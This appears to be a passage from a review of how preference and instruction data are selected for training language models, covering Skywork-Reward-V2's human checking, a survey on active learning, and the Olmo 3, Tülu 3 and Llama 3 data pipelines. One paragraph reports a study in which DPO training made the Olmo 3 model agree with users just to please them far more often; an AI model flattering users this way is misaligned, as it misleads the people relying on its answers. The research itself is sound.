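A separate project did test the contribution of human labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million public preference pairs and trained eight reward models on the 26 million that passed their checks. Their pipeline looks for pairs like those on which the current reward model is wrong or unsure. For each human-checked pair, it retrieves $k$ similar unchecked pairs:

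$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5,\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5,\end{cases}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the checked label. A wrongly ranked pair leads to eight new ones, a pair at 0.6 to four, and a pair at 0.95 to one. Language models then label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The rule therefore mostly directs cheap labels.

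The researchers tested parts of this pipeline on a random sample of unchecked pairs. Filtering the sample with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs added another 0.9. Human checking raised the score by 2.3 points, even though the pairs were not chosen for difficulty.

The gain also depended on how people checked the pairs. Starting from a score of 71.0, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when raters also had a description of the task and guidelines for the specific pair, and to 3.2 points with the full procedure, which included search engines and language models for checking facts and code. Giving raters better information and tools made more difference here than many selection rules do in other studies.

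For the rest of the collection, the pipeline kept pairs whose labels agreed with its reward models and language-model judges. In an additional run, the researchers reversed the labels of the rejected pairs and added them to the training data. The 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the rejected labels in this public collection were wrong. Gao and colleagues gained much less from reversing labels on UltraFeedback, so the share of wrong labels probably differs between datasets.

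### Whether practitioners use active learning

For *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language technology. Of the 120 who had used computational methods to cope with a shortage of labels, 63 had tried active learning. In a similar survey in 2009, 20% of respondents had used it to support labelling.

The new survey also covered 33 projects since 2020 in which people labelled data chosen by active learning. Uncertainty sampling was the most common selection rule. Respondents considered active learning effective in 67% of the projects, and 28 of the 33 said they would use it again. More than half would accept a wait of a day between rounds, so the three-minute cycles in Oh and colleagues' experiments would be unlikely to deter them.

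These figures probably overstate how common and how useful the method is. The researchers personally invited 601 people who had published active-learning papers. Most respondents work in academia, and people who had a bad experience may have been less likely to answer. The respondents also judged effectiveness by impression. In 39% of the projects, labelling stopped when the money ran out, so those projects don't show how many labels random selection would have needed.

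The projects also differ greatly from training an assistant. Most used small models such as BERT, and only two used a model with at least a billion parameters. Among people who had not used active learning, 49% said they lacked the expertise and 37% expected it to take too much work to set up, while only 14% doubted that it works.

Some users complained that labels chosen for one model may suit another less well. Respondents reported this problem in 15% of the projects, and biased samples also in 15%. The risk is greater for a developer who wants to reuse a preference dataset across several generations of models. A random sample is not skewed towards any particular model's weaknesses.

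### How open models filter their data

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes filters developed mainly for reasoning data and also used for instruction data. They remove examples with unsuitable licences, cut-off answers, or answers that fail checks of mathematics, code or explicit instructions, regardless of how difficult the examples are. Each filtering phase removed 0% to 1% of most datasets. Even ten phases at 1% would keep about 90% of the examples, whereas many of the selection methods in earlier sections keep 10% or less.

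The released instruction dataset has about 2.15 million examples and the preference dataset about 260,000 pairs, according to *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026). *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) divides the preference pairs into three groups. About 125,000 follow the delta learning hypothesis and need no judge. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 chose winning and losing models from a pool of 23, and the last 10,000 cover longer conversations. This recipe favors pairs with clear differences in quality over near-ties.

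Delta learning pairs, which need no judge, may make a model more sycophantic. The same study measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model agreed with users just to please them. The rate more than doubled after DPO, and it was higher after training only on delta learning pairs than after training only on GPT-judged pairs. Developers who use such pairs to save labels should therefore check for unwanted behavior as well as benchmark scores.

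The same institute took a similar approach with its earlier Tülu 3 models. The developers assembled data by skill, removed overlaps with test questions, and had GPT-4o judge the preference data. The preference dataset for the 8-billion-parameter model has about 273,000 pairs. Geng and colleagues put the total cost of the labels at roughly $10,000, which works out to about 4 cents per pair.

Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes a pipeline that used difficulty to select instruction examples. Models scored each example for quality and difficulty. The developers then grouped similar examples, ranked the examples in each group by the product of the two scores, and skipped any that were too similar to those already kept. For preference data, human raters also recorded how strongly they preferred a response, and the developers trained only on the clearer preferences, which saved no labeling because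 the near-ties had already been labeled.

Filtering by success rate is easier to find in reinforcement learning, where systems such as Kimi k1.5 and DAPO used versions of it.

### Why adoption is weak evidence

A selection rule can stay in a successful pipeline without contributing to its success. Developers change the data, the model and the training settings together, and they have little reason to remove a step that does no visible harm. In the Skywork pipeline, for instance, tests on random pairs showed how much of the success came from careful human checking. From the benchmark results alone, readers could have concluded that searching for the model's errors was the key step.

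Active learning may be missing from a pipeline even if it works. At 4 cents a label, halving the Tülu 3 preference labels would have saved only about $5,000, which could easily be less than the cost of building and testing an active learning loop. The same loop might be worthwhile for a hospital that needs doctors to compare medical answers. Several pipelines using the same rule are also weaker evidence for it than they seem, because teams copy one another's recipes and the companies with the strongest models publish few details about their training data.

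A direct test would be relatively cheap. Having people label 5,000 selected comparisons and 5,000 random ones would cost at least about $10,000 at Lambert's prices. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) calls a random subset of the same size the "minimum causal control" for selection by disagreement. It also proposes control groups with similar initial scores, because prompts that cause disagreement may just be hard. It warns that these prompts may also produce longer answers. The developer should also record how long human raters spend on each comparison.
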